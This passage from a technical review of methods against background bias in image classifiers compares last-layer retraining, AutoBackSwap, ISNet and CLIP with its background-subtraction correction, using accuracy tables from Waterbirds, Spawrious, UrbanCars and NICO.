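A new final layer can only combine features that the backbone already computes, so ordinary training must have produced useful features of the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of correlation between bird type and background, then testing them on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background.

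| Birds on their usual background in training | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without exceptions recognises birds on a grey background almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. It has learned the right features but gives too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a picture is roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone.

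These networks started with features from ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned little about birds from Waterbirds itself. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit matched the class in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. A new final layer still recovered the harder feature when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but worked less well for cars and trucks. When the digit did not match the class in 1% of the training images, a new final layer recovered nearly all the available accuracy in every case.

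A pretrained backbone often already has the features that RSC is meant to make it learn, which may be one reason RSC adds so little to networks pretrained with labels. RSC could be more useful for networks trained from random weights on a few thousand NICO photographs, because these networks may lack good object features.

Once the backbone has computed the pictures' features, last-layer retraining takes only minutes on one graphics card, even with the 1.2 million pictures of Stylized ImageNet, and has one setting to tune. But it cannot correct everything. On stylised pictures, it raised the shape bias of an ImageNet network from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important information before its last layer.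 They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by training the new classifier on selected features from all the layers.

The balanced set must also contain exceptions. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the data available for training, last-layer retraining scored 15.1% on the worst group, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. The backbone can learn about birds without these exceptions, but the new final layer needs them to learn that the background is unreliable.

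### Inferring the exceptions from mistakes

Some methods try to find the exceptions without background labels for the training images. Just Train Twice (JTT), like LfF, gives extra weight to images that a first network got wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%, about 12 points above ordinary training. However, JTT's developers used background labels in the validation set to choose its settings.

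Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) applies the same idea to the last layer, giving more weight to images on which the original network has a high loss. In the tests by Roder and Schweighofer, AFR reached 78.6%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training and 90.7% for last-layer retraining with background labels. Using the labels therefore added about 12 points over AFR. When the training images included no exceptions to the background correlation, AFR scored 22.2%, again below ordinary training. The network's remaining mistakes are then on blurred or unusual birds and are unrelated to the background.

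### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

Masks that outline the objects are useful even when the training set has no exceptions. Roder and Schweighofer use masks in Automated Background Swapping (AutoBackSwap), which works as follows:

1. A person divides some of the training images into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and marks the squares that contain the object.
2. A small network, the detector, learns from these examples and predicts masks for all the other images.
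3. A pretrained image generator fills the hole that each object leaves in its background.
4. During training, the algorithm resizes, rotates and shifts each object and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.

For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images in a little over four hours. AutoBackSwap uses two masks for each image. A strict mask cuts out the object with little background attached, and a generous mask removes the object from the background so that no part of the bird remains. AutoBackSwap then picks a class at random and a background from that class, which breaks the correlation between class and background without background labels.

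The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's earlier method also alters the images, but it uses precise masks for the whole training set. It trains the network to make the same prediction when the background changes and to stop predicting that class when the object is removed.

| Training | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
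| Mixup, CutMix and colour changes | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang, Adam and Goldenberg | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

AutoBackSwap loses less than a point when the exceptions disappear, while every method without masks loses more than 40 points. General augmentation improved results in the NICO Challenge but doesn't help here. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that it strengthens the reliance on backgrounds.

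Waterbirds may favour AutoBackSwap, because the Waterbirds test images are also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles avoid this by using generated images in which object and scene belong together. Spawrious shows four dog breeds in six settings. In its one-to-one tests, each breed has its own main background in training, but 10% of its training images use a background common to all breeds. In its many-to-many tests, each breed has two backgrounds in training and swaps them with other breeds in the test. Roder and Schweighofer used the same many-to-many design for Spurious Vehicles, which has 4,096 images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks on city streets, highways, rural roads and rough ground.

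| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, one-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% |
| Dogs, one-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 72.5% |
| Dogs, many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% |
| Vehicles | 9.5% | 4.8% | 87.2% |

The gain on vehicles is very large, and AutoBackSwap clearly helps in two of these three tests on dogs. It has no advantage in the easy test, where ordinary training already does well. On the hard dog test, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.6 points between runs, so the 13-point gain is less certain than the others.

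Mask quality matters more than the quality of the filled-in scenery. Filling the hole with the image's average colour was only about two points worse than using the generator. Marking too few squares as "bird" hurt accuracy much more than marking too many, presumably because parts of birds then stayed in the backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer tuned all the methods partly by worst-group accuracy on validation images, so even AutoBackSwap benefited from some background labels. Like CGN, AutoBackSwap cannot correct a bias in the object itself, such as its pose, and it can place animals in implausible positions.

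*ForAug* (2025) applies a similar method to the training of vision transformers. It selects cut-outs that strongly suggest the right class and fills the remaining backgrounds so that they don't suggest that class. It discards the 10% of backgrounds in which the filled area covers at least 80% of the picture. Separating objects from backgrounds takes about twice as much compute as training one medium-sized transformer, but researchers can reuse the results in later training runs.

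### Penalising attention to the background

*Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) describes ISNet, which uses masks without generating new images. ISNet builds on a technique that traces a classifier's score back through the layers and assigns each pixel a share of it, producing a heatmap. During training, it penalizes any large heatmap value outside the object, whether that value raises or lowers the score. The trained network needs neither masks nor heatmaps and runs as fast as an ordinary one.

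The ISNet test used 501 photographs of Pekingese, pugs and Tibetan mastiffs. In training, each breed had its own geometric shape in the background, such as a circle or a triangle. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the three breeds. For each breed, F1 combines the share of its dogs that the classifier finds with how often the classifier is right when it names that breed.

| Classifier | Same shapes in the test | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
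|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| Background erased before classification | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 |
| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| Ordinary, trained without shapes | Not tested | 0.556 | Not tested |

ISNet's score hardly changes with the shapes and matches the score of an ordinary classifier trained without them. The penalty therefore removed the planted bias without making the network better at recognising dogs. A dog is easier to tell apart from a geometric shape than from grass or water, so the experiment does not show how well ISNet handles natural scenery.

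ISNet's penalty requires a mask for every training image. Bassi and colleagues had only rectangles around the dogs, so they used a pretrained network to turn them into masks. ISNet also ignores the background even when it would be useful.

### CLIP on NICO and UrbanCars

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images and text together. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and training brings the output for each image close to the output for its caption. To classify a new image, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the dataset being classified.

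In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, the smallest CLIP model (ViT-B/32) averages 96.9% over NICO's 19 classes. RSC, CNBB and DSL reach at most 78% on NICO, with networks trained from random weights. CLIP learned from more than 2.3 billion captioned images, while NICO has 25,000. NICO's photographs come from web searches, so some could be among CLIP's training images.

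Despite its high average, CLIP's accuracy still depends on the context. In the worst context for each class, it falls to 67% for buses, 70% for trucks, 73% for cats and 78% for cars, but is still 98% for elephants.

The weakness is much greater on UrbanCars. Its classes are "urban" and "country" cars, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows how well four CLIP models of increasing size perform and how much a proposed correction helps.

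| CLIP model | Usual background and object | Unusual object | Unusual background | Unusual background, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 79.6% | 75.2% | 36.4% | 44.0 to 50.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.0% | 70.0% | 37.2% | 45.6 to 48.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.4% | 73.6% | 32.8% | 34.8 to 36.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | 84.0% | 68.4% | 34.4% | 44.0 to 47.2% |

Every model does worse than guessing on unusual backgrounds, so the background often affects the prediction more than the car does. The larger models are no better than the smaller ones. The study gives no separate result for images in which both the background and the second object are unusual. In the Whac-A-Mole study, these images were the hardest for ordinary training.

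Class names may explain part of the difference between NICO and UrbanCars. "Urban" and "country" describe places as well as cars, so if CLIP's prompts contained these words, a city street would match "urban" whatever car was on it. "Cow" and "bus" don't describe places. Tests on birds and dogs fit this explanation. Roder and Schweighofer found that a very large CLIP model scored only 31.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds, where one class name contains the word "water". On the dog breeds of Spawrious, its worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4%, and it beat AutoBackSwap in three of the six tests. They attribute the good results to the many dog pictures in CLIP's training data and to weaker links between breeds and backgrounds.

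### Correcting CLIP without retraining

The correction in the table works on CLIP's internal representation of a photograph. CLIP divides the picture into patches, and its final representation is roughly a sum of contributions from these patches. A patch that matches none of the class names counts mostly as background. Adding up the background patches gives an estimate of how CLIP would represent the scene without the object, and the correction subtracts the score of that scene:

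$$\text{corrected score}(c)=S(\text{image},c)-S(\text{background},c)$$

Suppose CLIP scores a photograph of a landbird on water 3.0 for "waterbird" and 2.4 for "landbird", and scores the background alone 1.5 and 0.4. Subtracting the background scores leaves 1.5 for "waterbird" and 2.0 for "landbird", so the corrected prediction is "landbird", which is right. The method also combines the object's patches with representations of other scenes and averages the resulting scores. These scenes can come from a collection of photographs, other test images or written descriptions.

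On Waterbirds, the correction raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 34.6% to between 65.7% and 79.2%, depending on the source of the scenes. On UrbanCars, accuracy on unusual backgrounds never exceeded 50% with the correction. One possible reason is that a patch of city street matches the class "urban" so well that it counts as part of the car.

The gains on NICO amount to only a few photographs. With ViT-B/16, accuracy on buses in their worst context rose from 73.3% to 91.1%. These figures fit a context of only 45 photographs, so the gain is eight more photographs classified correctly. For cars, the gain was one photograph, and average accuracy fell by about three points. The correction adds almost no computing time, but the version that uses photographs of other scenes requires someone to choose suitable kinds of places for each dataset.

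Describing the bias in words can help too, but less reliably. B2T finds keywords for a suspected bias and adds them to CLIP's text descriptions. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 34.6% to 56.2% but lowered that of ViT-L/14 from 52.5% to 48.1%. On NICO, the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on trains in their worst context fell from 98.4% to 54.2%. A description that doesn't fit the scene can reduce CLIP's accuracy as much as the background does.

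Most methods for finding unknown biases look for groups of images on which a classifier does badly, so they need a defined task and correct labels. *SPELUNKA* (2026) aims to find and name such biases in vision-language models without a defined task.

### Newer vision-language models

The newest models tested on Waterbirds are SAM 3, which outlines objects named in words, and Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures. Both date from late 2025, and there seem to be no published results on Waterbirds, UrbanCars or NICO for the leading models of 2026. Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy of 38.0% for SAM 3 and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL. They had instructed Qwen3-VL to ignore the background, and its accuracy dropped considerably without that instruction. Such an instruction is easy to add, but only if someone already suspects that the background affects the model's answers.

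Models that write about pictures can also name objects that are not there. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) links this to objects and backgrounds that often occur together, so a model may report an object because the scene is typical of it. *MVI-Bench* (2025) tests such models on pairs of normal and misleading images. Only a small part of the benchmark covers spurious correlations, but the paper identifies training that rewards correct answers, regardless of what in the picture they are based on, as a likely cause.

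### Information and cost

The methods above start with more information than RSC, CNBB and DSL, so higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that their algorithms are better. CGN is closer to the methods that use masks, because it depends on a network trained on outlined objects.

| Method | Information beyond class labels | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | None | Finding and hiding features during training |
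| CNBB and DSL | None | Computing image weights for every batch |
| CGN | Pretrained image generator and outline network | Adapting the generator, from 12 to more than 200 hours |
| Group DRO | Background label for every training image | Labelling, and several runs to choose the settings |
| Last-layer retraining | Background labels for a balanced set with exceptions | Labelling, then minutes of computing |
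| AutoBackSwap | Rough masks for 287 to 400 images, pretrained generator | About four hours of labelling for Waterbirds |
| ISNet | Mask for every training image | Outlining the objects, and computing heatmaps during training |
| CLIP | Billions of captioned images | Pretraining, which its users do not have to repeat |

Whether background labels or masks take less time depends on how rare the exceptions are. Suppose last-layer retraining needs 50 waterbirds on land and 50 landbirds on water. If 5% of each kind are exceptions, someone has to look through about 2,000 photographs to find them. At seven seconds each, this takes about four hours, as long as marking the 287 masks. If only 1% are exceptions, it takes 10,000 photographs and about 19 hours, while the masks still take about four.
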